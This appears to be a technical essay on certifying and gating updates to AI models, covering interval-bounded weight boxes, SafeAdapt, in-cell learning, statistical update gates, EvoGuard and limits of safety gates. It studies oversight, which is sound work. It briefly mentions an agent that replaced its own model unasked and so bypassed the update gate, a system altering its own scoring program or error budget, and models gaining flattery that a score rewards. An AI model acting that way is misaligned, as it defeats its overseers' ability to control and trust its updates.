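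However, it covers only a single pair of answers. Real training uses thousands of pairs that share the same weights, and an update for one pair can reduce the margin of another. Xu and colleagues represent these interactions with one number fitted to each set of training runs. The resulting curves matched experiments on five families of models, but we can't use a fitted number to prove that the next update will keep $V$ from rising.

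## Updates confined to a certified region of weights

An operator who can't predict how the next update will change a model can still prove that every model in some region of weights meets a specification, then keep the weights inside that region. The proof covers every model in the region, so it holds whatever data or training method produced the update. The limits on the moon rocket's gain multiplier work the same way, confining one number per axis.

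Thorough testing of the current model is no substitute for a certified region. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that some language models pass all the standard alignment tests based only on inputs and outputs, yet become severely misaligned after one benign update.

### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weights $T$ that contains the current weights $\theta$ and satisfies

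$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $\phi$ scores the model's behaviour on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ (lower is better), and $\delta$ is the highest average score the operator will accept. In the experiments $\phi$ measures errors, so $\delta = 0.1$ means an accuracy of at least 90%. Despite its name, this set is not yet invariant in the control-theory sense, because ordinary training can move the weights out of it and some mechanism has to bring them back.

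In a simple example, a model outputs $ax + by$, where $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1 and neither weight is negative. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. The largest output is $a + b$, at $x = y = 1$, so the safe weights are those with $a + b \le 1$, which form a triangle. The method looks for a box inside this triangle, rather than using the full triangle, with separate limits for each weight, such as $a \le 0.6$ and $b \le 0.4$. The largest output of any model in this box is exactly 1, so the whole box is certified.

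If an update leaves the box, projection clips each weight to its own limit.

| Proposed weights | Largest output | Weights after projection | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 |

The method clips the last update even though it is safe. The method is sound because it never allows an unsafe model, but it is conservative because it also blocks some safe ones. This box covers 48% of the triangle, and no box of this kind can cover more than half.

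The bound in the table does not depend on where the proposed weights came from. Even if an attacker chose the training data, the output would stay at or below 1, provided that the clipping runs last and nobody can switch it off.

### How to find the box

In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can work out the limits by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace every weight with an interval and pass the intervals through the layers to the output. If a weight lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and its input is 2, for example, the product lies between 1.0 and 1.2. For a classifier, they then compare the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's score is still the highest, every model with weights inside the intervals classifies that example correctly. This takes at most four times as much computation as running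 the network normally.

A box that contains only the current weights also passes, but it rules out all learning. The program therefore looks for the largest box that passes:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; |T(\alpha)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the list of limits, $|T(\alpha)|$ the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ the worst score that the intervals allow. This is a relaxed version of the real problem, since it considers only boxes and replaces the true worst case with an upper bound. Both simplifications err on the safe side. They can make the box too small but never make it invalid.

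The search widens the box while a second variable raises the penalty for breaking the constraint. The search needs gradients, but accuracy changes in jumps, so it uses the probability of the correct class instead. The resulting box may break the constraint slightly, so the certificate depends only on a final check that recomputes the bound for that box using accuracy itself.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. If the approved model in the example has weights (0.6, 0.3), the largest certified box that contains it is $a \le 0.6$, $b \le 0.4$, but $a$ is already at its limit. The smaller box $a \le 0.7$, $b \le 0.3$ would have allowed the update (0.7, 0.2). In real networks, the search likewise gave wide limits to weights that hardly affected the output and almost froze the important ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and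 pick whichever suits the new task.

In a test on handwritten digits, a certified box of weights computed without data from the second task allowed only 20% accuracy on that task. Using a small sample of that data to decide which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73% on average, though it varied a lot between runs.

### Tests on images and text

When tasks come one after another, the program computes a box of weights for each and keeps only the overlap, where the weights meet all the specifications so far. The tests used small networks or allowed updates to only a small part of the network.

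| Task | What updates may change | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | a small network with two convolutional layers | minimum accuracy on earlier digits |
| Small photographs, learned two classes at a time | the final classifier of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network | minimum accuracy on earlier classes |
| Hate speech in one collection of comments, then in five others | one linear layer | minimum balanced accuracy on the first collection |
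| Sentiment of English texts, then of texts in other languages | one linear layer | minimum balanced accuracy on English |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.)

On the digits, the certified method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. On the photographs, it was better than those methods at telling animals from vehicles, although its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they reached, as is normal for a worst-case bound. In the text tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the certified minimums as conservative but high enough to be useful. The restriction sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task, but the method also matched or beat an uncertified baseline in some cases.

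The text tests are easier than they may sound, because the updates changed only a small classifier. The large language models that turned each text into a list of numbers for the classifier stayed fixed.

Certification adds a modest amount of computation. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 seconds for the uncertified methods and 70 seconds for InterContiNet, an earlier method that also limits each weight to an interval.

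### SafeAdapt and the frozen lake

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In one test, an agent learns to cross a grid representing a frozen lake without falling into holes. The holes then move, and the agent has to learn the new layout while staying safe on the old one.

Because an updated policy may leave the agent's usual route across the old lake, SafeAdapt lists every state in which at least one action could lead straight into a hole, together with the actions that are safe there. It then computes a box of weights within which the policy's most likely action is safe in every listed state. A policy with weights in this box never steps into a hole on the old lake, whatever route it takes.

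The search again needs a smooth substitute, this time the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the most likely action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means that one of them has more than 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. Below the threshold, the most likely action can be safe or unsafe. If the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the agent acts safely. If the safe actions have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the agent steps into the hole, even though the safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61.

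The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every state, and an original policy that passes the test. It also assumes the agent always takes its most likely action. An agent that instead picks actions at random according to their probabilities could still choose an unsafe one up to a third of the time when it has two actions to choose from.

The table shows results averaged over ten runs on a 4×4 lake, after the agent learned the second layout. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard method that penalizes changes to important weights.

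| Method | Old lake: dangerous states handled safely | Old lake: crossings without a fall | New lake: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single wrong action on the usual route is enough to ruin nearly every crossing, so 88% in the first column can appear beside 10% in the second. On an 8×8 lake, the unprotected agent was safe in only 49% of the dangerous states and EWC in 79%. SafeAdapt stayed at 100%, but its success rate on the new lake fell to 88%, while the other two reached 100%.

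The guarantee does not preserve skill. In a second game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After the update, it still avoided all the poisoned apples of the first task, but its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with no protection. The guarantee also does not cover the holes in the new lake. SafeAdapt's advantage over a safety filter is that nothing has to check or correct the agent's actions after training.

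### A language model whose file stays the same

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a property of the model's file, rather than of its behaviour as SafeAdapt does. This lets the method work with language models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Developers often release language models with 4-bit weights. The file stores one of 16 levels for each weight and one scale for each block of weights. Rounding to these levels loses the exact value, so each level represents an interval of values, called a cell. If neighbouring levels are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, everything between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. The model in use can then have a weight of 0.13 while the released file still stores 0.1.

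Training adjusts only the position within the cell:

$$w = \hat w + M\tanh(z),$$

where $\hat w$ is the stored value, $M$ the distance from it to the nearer wall (less a small margin), and $z$ the quantity that training changes. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no training step can push $w$ out of its cell. The cells therefore form a certified box like those above, with no need for projection.

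Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights with the original scales reproduces the original file bit for bit. The update is a separate, much smaller file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly. The proof requires the original scales because recomputing them could change the levels of weights that the update did not modify.

It also requires number formats precise enough to keep each weight inside its cell, which was not always true in practice. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 37,443 weights were outside their cells after one update, because some blocks had scales too small for the 16-bit format that stored the weights between updates. Freezing 272,192 weights in those blocks fixed the problem with almost no downside, and a script can now check a released file for such blocks before training starts. In the largest run, all 24 billion weights rounded back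 correctly. Two long runs at a smaller size each left one weight out of 1.4 billion outside its cell.

Claims about what the model learns rest on measurements, not proofs. The method taught published models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts, such as drug approvals and lottery draws. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, correct answers rose from 1.6% to 95.7%, but the same update raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on unrelated stories from 28.7 to 48.3. The model in use had become clearly worse at predicting those stories, even though the file had not changed.

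The bound made training more robust. At the method's learning rate, an ordinary adapter without the bound wrecked the model in all three runs. At a lower rate, the adapter learned about as many facts as the method and damaged unrelated text less, but merging it into the weights changed the file.

The certified property guarantees little about the model's behaviour. In a far worse case, an ordinary adapter on a 4-billion-parameter model trained very badly, and the researchers then clipped every weight back into its cell. The file was intact, but the perplexity was 3.2 million instead of 9.3. Liu and colleagues write that "a guarantee about the artifact is not a guarantee about the function", and they don't claim that safety tests of the released model apply to the updated one. The practical benefit is that an operator can reliably return to the old model. A stored copy would also allow this,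 but here the approved file never leaves the device.

### A sample of examples, or one old task

The certificates of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues rest on a limited number of examples, and critics may ask what they say about any others. The reply is a statistical correction. To guarantee an accuracy of 90% with 95% confidence, the worst-case accuracy on 1,000 examples must be at least 93.9%, because

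$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039.$$

With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough. This covers every model in the box at once, because the program bounds the worst model on each example.

The correction is valid only if the examples were not used to choose the box. The paper requires held-out examples, but its printed algorithm uses the same data to train the model and to compute the box, so a strict certificate would need a fresh set. The examples must also come from the same source as the future inputs. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the certificate still holds only for the kinds they asked before.

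SafeAdapt avoids sampling by listing every dangerous state, which works for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. Both methods deliberately protect only old tasks, because nobody can guarantee good results on new data that an attacker might have chosen.

### Loose bounds in deep networks

Interval bounds ignore how quantities depend on one another. Suppose a unit's output $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two later units copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. If every layer doubled the interval width, an uncertainty of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten layers.

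To pass the check, the search then has to limit the early layers so tightly that they are practically frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the method applies in principle to a model of any size. In their larger tests, they let updates change only the final classifier. For a single linear layer whose classes have separate weights, the bound on each example is exact, so the problem mostly disappears. The average of these bounds may still overstate how bad any single model can be, because different examples may have different worst models.

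Anisimov and colleagues point to verification methods with tighter bounds, which take more computing. Their networks had two hidden layers of at most 256 units each. Neither team certified changes to the inner layers of a language model, where systems such as Composer learn from their users.

### Honest and harmless

A more basic difficulty is that the program needs a formula for $\phi$. "Classifies at least 90% of these comments correctly" has one, and "refuses these 10,000 requests" could probably be given one, but "is honest" and "is harmless" have none. A certificate for a list of refusals also wouldn't cover requests that aren't on the list.

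If a model's safe behaviour came from an identifiable group of weights, an operator could freeze that group and train the rest. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding such weights, using ten sets of harmful requests. If the weights were a fixed feature of the model, every set should have led to the same ones. The researchers could not reproduce the results of one method. With the other three, for most models and settings, the weights found with all ten sets made up between 28% and 72% of those found with at least one set. The share fell to well under half once the researchers removed weights that also mattered for ordinary requests.

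This means that freezing "the safety weights" is not yet a reliable shortcut. It doesn't refute certified boxes, because none of the four methods proves anything about the weights it selects.

The case for the method is strongest in fields where even a narrow specification is useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite guidance from US medical regulators that allows device makers to update their models according to a plan if they can show in advance that the updates are safe. A guaranteed minimum accuracy on known cases would be useful evidence of safety, although it wouldn't prove that an update is harmless.

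### Running out of room

Each new specification can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. In the box example, suppose a second task requires an output of at least 0.5 when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so that $a \ge 0.5$. This leaves $a$ between 0.5 and 0.6, a sixth of the original box. If a third task requires $b \ge 0.3$, a twenty-fourth of the original box is left.

In-cell learning has the same problem. If a weight moves from 0.10 to 0.13 in a cell that spans 0.05 to 0.15, its room, meaning the distance to the nearer wall, shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and the next update starts from there. Liu and colleagues prove that the average room cannot grow if updates are equally likely to go either way. In most of their sequences with the smaller model, each task left 78% to 85% of the room that remained before it. At 80% per task, about 11% of the original room would be left after ten tasks. The model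 can therefore lose its ability to learn without triggering a monitor that checks only for violations.

One remedy is to compute a new region around the current weights. For certified boxes, this requires stored examples from the old tasks, and it improved accuracy considerably in the digit tests. For in-cell learning, it means rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file, which needs its own approval. This rounding changed between 1% and 35% of the stored levels.

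Even this did not fully restore learning. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on six tasks in sequence, issuing a new file after every second task and continuing to retrain on old material. The model retained at least 94% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but the share of new facts it learned fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the last.

Another option is to replace the hard limit with a penalty. *InTAct* (2025) also uses interval arithmetic to bound how far a network's outputs can drift on protected inputs, but it adds that bound to the training loss instead of enforcing a maximum. Training can always continue, but a strong enough signal from the new task can outweigh the penalty.

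## Testing every update before it is accepted

An operator without a certified region of weights can let an update change the model freely, test the result, and put it into use only if it passes. This update gate requires examples and a way to score them, but no proof about every model in a region. Cursor's coding agent goes through such a gate every five hours, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 also went through one. Any gate based on testing will sometimes pass a model that is worse than the one it replaces. With hundreds of updates a year, the important figure is the chance that this happens at least once.

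### How errors add up

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing an update that does not help. Over 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The risk is higher still if developers use the same examples to choose an update and to judge it. If 100 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on a 1,000-question test will typically be about 83%, purely by chance. A developer who picks that model will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

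Choosing when to stop testing can mislead in the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability figure and releases its system once the figure looks good. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the team fixed the number of examples beforehand. A team that keeps adding examples until the result looks good will eventually get a good result, even for a useless update.

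### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, which is hard to get for a neural network that learns from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of error over the system's whole life.

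The system proposes updates and confirms them in separate steps. It may generate candidates in any way and compare them on development data. It then freezes one candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the error it will tolerate in this test. Only then, it draws fresh examples and scores both versions on each. The candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence is strong enough. Either way, the error tolerated in this test counts against the system's error budget.

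Let $\delta$ be the total budget, for example 5%, and $\alpha_n$ the share for the $n$th confirmation test. A valid test accepts a candidate that is no better with probability at most $\alpha_n$. The chance of ever making this mistake is therefore at most

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots \le \delta.$$

Earlier results may influence which candidate comes next, as long as the system fixes the candidate and its share before it sees the new examples.

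Let $U$ be the expected score of the current version, between 0 and 1. If the scoring rule and the source of examples stay the same, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $U$ never falls over the whole series of updates. So $V = 1-U$ behaves like a Lyapunov function, and the guarantee doesn't depend on predicting what training will do. It also rules out a slow decline in which each version is one point worse than the last, a difference too small for a test to detect. A gate that rejected only visibly harmful updates would accept these, but this one requires evidence of improvement.

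The guarantee depends on how well the scoring rule $U$ measures what matters. If $U$ rewards flattery, updates that make the system more flattering can pass the test, however small the error budget. The average score can also rise while rare, severe failures become more common. The system must also be unable to alter the scoring program, the test data or the record of its error budget. An agent that replaces its own model without being asked, as one did in Irregular's experiments, would bypass the gate.

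*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, introduced a forerunner, Seldonian algorithms, in 2019. The user defines an undesirable behaviour and the highest chance of it they will tolerate. The algorithm trains on one part of the data and tests the result on another, and if the test fails it returns no solution. An example on the group's UMass website predicts the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. A user might forbid predictions that systematically favour men over women. The test covers a single training run, whereas Wu and colleagues spread one budget over many runs.

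### Evidence as winnings

Wu and colleagues measure the evidence for a candidate as the wealth of a gambler who bets that it is better than the current version. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fifth of their wealth on each example. The wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if only the candidate answers correctly, by 0.8 if only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same. When the candidate is no better, the bets don't favor the gambler, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 33 is then at most 1 in 33, or about 3%.

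An e-value is a measure of evidence with this property: it is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the update does not help. For score differences $X_i$ between −1 and 1 and a stake of $\lambda$, the gambler's wealth after $n$ examples is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i),$$

and the gate accepts the candidate as soon as $E_n \ge 1/\alpha$. The limit on errors covers every moment of the game, so the operator may look at the result after each example and stop whenever the wealth is high enough. This solves the timing problem.

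The stake determines how small an improvement the test can detect. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a win and a loss together multiply the wealth by 0.96, so the candidate has to win about 55% of the examples where the versions differ before the wealth tends to grow. With a smaller stake, the test can detect smaller improvements, but the wealth grows more slowly.

### What a lifetime budget costs

The shares must add up to the budget even if the updates never end. One choice is

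$$\alpha_n = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

which works because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The first test gets a share of 3% and the tenth 0.03%. With a stake of a fifth, a candidate that never loses needs 20 wins to pass the first test and 45 to pass the tenth.

The number of tests needed is easiest to work out for a safety requirement. Suppose testing must show that each new model fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests, and the gate rejects a model after a single failure. A model that fails on exactly 0.1% passes $N$ tests with probability $0.999^N$. This probability must be at most $\alpha_n$, so $N$ must be about $1{,}000 \times \ln(1/\alpha_n)$. The last column of the table is for a model that fails on 0.01% of requests, a tenth of the required limit.

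| Update | Share of the budget | Tests without a failure | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3,500 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.030% | 8,100 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 12,700 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 17,300 | 18% |

The number of tests per update grows slowly, by about 4,600 for every tenfold increase in the number of updates, but the total is still large. The first 100 updates, which take only three weeks at one every five hours, need about 1.1 million tests. The gate also rejects more and more good models. A gate that allowed a few failures would accept more good models but need more tests for each.

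Small improvements take far more examples to confirm than large ones. With the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 197,000 examples are enough for a candidate that is one percentage point better to have an 80% chance of passing at update 1, and about 339,000 are enough at update 10. More powerful tests need fewer examples, but with any standard test, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number needed.

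### Wrong acceptances and missed improvements

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a small problem where they knew the right answers. A program had to choose the settings of a numerical method for 36 integrals, and it considered 40 changes per run. They compared three gates: the shared budget, quick screening on eight examples, and a separate 5% error limit for each test. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs per gate.

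| Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Integrals solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shared budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The shared budget prevented screening's errors using nine times the resources, but so did the simpler limit per test. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, screening made no errors either, and all three methods reached the same final result.

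The budget did worse in simulations where the best available updates brought only a small gain. Compared with a 5% limit per test, it cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%, but it also cut the number of real improvements accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3. Nearly all the errors it prevented were updates with no effect. The limit per test let a harmful update through in only one run out of 2,000.

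Part of the loss came from capping each test at 512 examples. At the tenth test, a typical small improvement had a 4.6% chance of passing, and no test with the same cap and error share could have raised that chance above 14.6%.

Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier, but for only two updates. On 25,000 examples, the first candidate corrected 3,941 of the old model's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points better on the development data, but on fresh examples it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure can work on a real network, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory because they can't confirm from the surviving records that the accepted updates passed a valid test.

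### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Much of the learning after release changes text rather than weights. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite a page of instructions, called a skill, after every task. It scored each rewrite on private test tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites by a small language model, 42% scored lower than the version they came from. The same model, when trained specifically to write good skills, did little better, with 40% of its 900 rewrites scoring lower.

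Running a full set of tests after every task would take far more work than the task itself, so EvoGuard does the testing in advance. Wang and colleagues scored a pool of skills, paired those with clearly different scores, and trained a small language model to pick the better skill in each pair from their text alone. In use, this selector reads the old and new skills once and keeps the one it rates higher. The table gives success rates in percent.

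| Tasks | No skill | Every rewrite accepted | EvoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game, average of two agents | 36.7 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| School science experiments in a text game | 10.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Programming problems | 26.1 | 25.7 | 28.4 |

EvoGuard accepted about 43% of the rewrites in the household tests. Untrained models used as the gate accepted about 70%, and the agents did no better on average with them than with no gate.

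EvoGuard's selector is a useful filter, but it offers no guarantee. It was right on 95% of unseen pairs overall, but on only 86% of pairs of a parent and its rewrite, which is the choice it makes in use. No error budget limits how its mistakes add up. The agent also did better without any skill on some kinds of task, and the selector can't help when every available version is bad. Wang and colleagues trained the selector on task success and recommend separate safety checks. Those checks are needed because memories of useful procedures made agents less safe in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and nothing in EvoGuard's training would filter such memories out.

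Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a rule with a guarantee for agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools. It separates the tasks an agent used to fail from those it used to pass. Let $Z$ be the failure rate, $L$ what the gains on failed tasks add to the overall score, and $D$ the average size of the changes on the other tasks, up or down. The overall score then rises by at least

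$$L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

If the agent fails on 20% of tasks, $L$ is 0.06, and $D$ is at most 0.05, then the gain is at least 0.02. The rule also subtracts the possible measurement error. The guaranteed gains add up from one update to the next.

The rule can't confirm improvements in very good agents, because it counts the whole permitted change as a loss. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks, $D$ may be up to 0.05, and the measurement errors add up to 0.03. The rule then can't confirm improvements once the agent's average score reaches about 92%. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that can confirm improvements at higher scores because it measures each candidate's actual losses.

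In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) combines such a gate and a fixed error budget with several ways of finding better solutions. On 52 programming tasks, the complete system solved four more with one strong model and five more with another. These gains can't be attributed to the gate alone. Wu and colleagues point out that Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe.

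### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, some medical device makers already work with a legal version of an update gate. They normally need separate permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a device, but a predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for a set of future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

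Before making any of the changes, the manufacturer has to set out a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A change covered by the plan then needs no new application, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

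For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and set a minimum accuracy in advance. A new version that meets the minimum could go into use under the plan, but the plan would not cover using the program to look for a different disease. Such plans suit devices with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general coding agent could hardly list every way an update might change its behaviour.

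As in a Statistical Gödel Machine, the test is set before the candidate update exists. But a plan limits the total risk over many updates only if its tests are designed to limit that total. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon, who studied this problem for medical software in 2021. If each version only has to be "not much worse" than the last, quality can decline over a series of approved updates, which Feng and colleagues call bio-creep.

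### Gates that sort safe updates from unsafe ones

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can run forever with limited risk and still allow continued improvement. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts update $n$ if it is unsafe, and $g_n$ the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. He requires

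$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n g_n = \infty.$$

The second condition excludes a gate that avoids risk by rejecting nearly everything.

His theorem concerns classifiers, which take some measurements of an update and label it safe or unsafe. It assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that unsafe updates can produce any measurements that safe ones typically produce, and that the measurements never separate the two kinds too sharply. Then there are constants $C$ and $\beta < 1$ such that

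$$g_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}.$$

For example, if $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 2/3, then $g_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^{4/3}$, and its sum is finite. Scrivens proves that the sum is finite for every schedule that falls like $1/n^p$ with $p > 1$, as long as the overlap is strong enough for that $p$. The gate can then be expected to accept only a finite number of safe updates, however long it runs.

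To see how severe this can be, suppose safe updates have an average test score of 1, unsafe ones have an average of 0, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The gate sets its threshold so that each $\delta_n$ equals its share of the 5% budget.

| Update | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.030% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 0.02% |

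Even if every proposal were safe, this gate would accept fewer than one of them on average in all eternity.

Scrivens's solution is to accept only updates that stay within a ball of weights around a verified model. If the verified model keeps a margin $m$ from every violation, and moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes its behaviour by at most $Ld$, then every model within $m/L$ of it is safe. The ball serves the same purpose as a certified box, and the gate only has to measure a distance. The gate rejects every unsafe update and, if updates are small enough, accepts a steady share of the safe ones. When the model nears the edge of the ball, the operator verifies it again and draws a new ball around it.

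The difference between classifiers and verifiers is less fundamental than it looks, because checking whether the weights lie in a ball is also a yes-or-no rule. The theorem does not apply to this rule because no unsafe update lies in the ball, which makes the assumption of overlap false there. The operator therefore needs to know of a region that contains no unsafe models.

### Does the theorem apply to real updates?

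Overlap is a realistic assumption for a gate that uses a few summary measurements. Scrivens found very little separation between safe and unsafe updates in three simulated robots. But the theorem also assumes that the gate gets no more information about update 1,000 than about update 1. A gate can avoid the limit by running more tests on each successive update. In the safety example with no permitted failures, the model that was ten times better than required passed at update $n$ with a probability of about $0.71/n^{0.2}$. These probabilities sum to infinity, although the total risk stays below 5%. The gate would accept about 35 of the first 100 such models. However, the number of tests must keep growing, though slowly, and the extra testing helps only with models that are clearly better than required.

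Wu and colleagues prove a complementary result that acceptances eventually stop if each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence and the error shares have a finite sum. Their bound on the number of acceptances is far too large to predict when they will stop.

Real systems also don't run forever, and Scrivens gives an exact limit for a finite number of updates. If the scores are those from the example and the chances of accepting each unsafe update add up to 1, a classifier can be expected to accept at most 9 of 100 safe updates, or 87 of a million. A million updates at one every five hours would take about 570 years. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to discrete changes, which would include rewritten instructions. The theorem's first condition also treats a wrong acceptance as something to avoid for all time, but an operator can often undo one by restoring the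 old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The ball's assumptions are harder to meet in large models. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compared the ball with 18 classifiers on a simulated robot controller with 240 weights. No classifier met both of Scrivens's conditions. Most kept accepting unsafe updates, and one soon rejected everything, while the ball accepted all 500 safe updates. But those updates were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged, and the ball accepted none when the updates were the same size.

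Moving the ball brought further gains, but the margin sometimes shrank almost to zero. On a robot arm among obstacles, it fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls in one of five runs. In another, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. Correct values of $m$ and $L$ would have ruled these out, but Scrivens had estimated $L$ from samples.

He also tested the method on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. During 200 training steps, 79% of the updates stayed inside the current ball, and the rest needed a full safety check of ten hostile prompts. When he used 50 prompts instead, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and so did the final model. $L$ was an estimate here too. With a proven value, only two or three training steps would fit inside a ball for a model of this size, so the operator would have to keep verifying the model again. Nobody has a better way to verify a language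 model than testing it on prompts.

### Gates that judge unrestricted programs

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on update testing that does not depend on statistics. The paper treats an agent as a computer program and a gate as another program that must always finish with a yes or a no. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. If agents can be any program, no gate can be both sound and complete.

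The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code doesn't help, because such an update exists whether or not anyone can find it.

This first result restricts real operators little. It concerns the worst case over all possible programs, and few operators need to accept every improvement. For example, a gate that accepts only updates with a checked proof is sound, although it misses infinitely many good ones. Real agents also run for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of candidates, it can find an improvement whenever there is one. A candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself runs out of time.

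The improvement is then only in the score that the gate can measure. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Round | Solved within the time limit | Solved later | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
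| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

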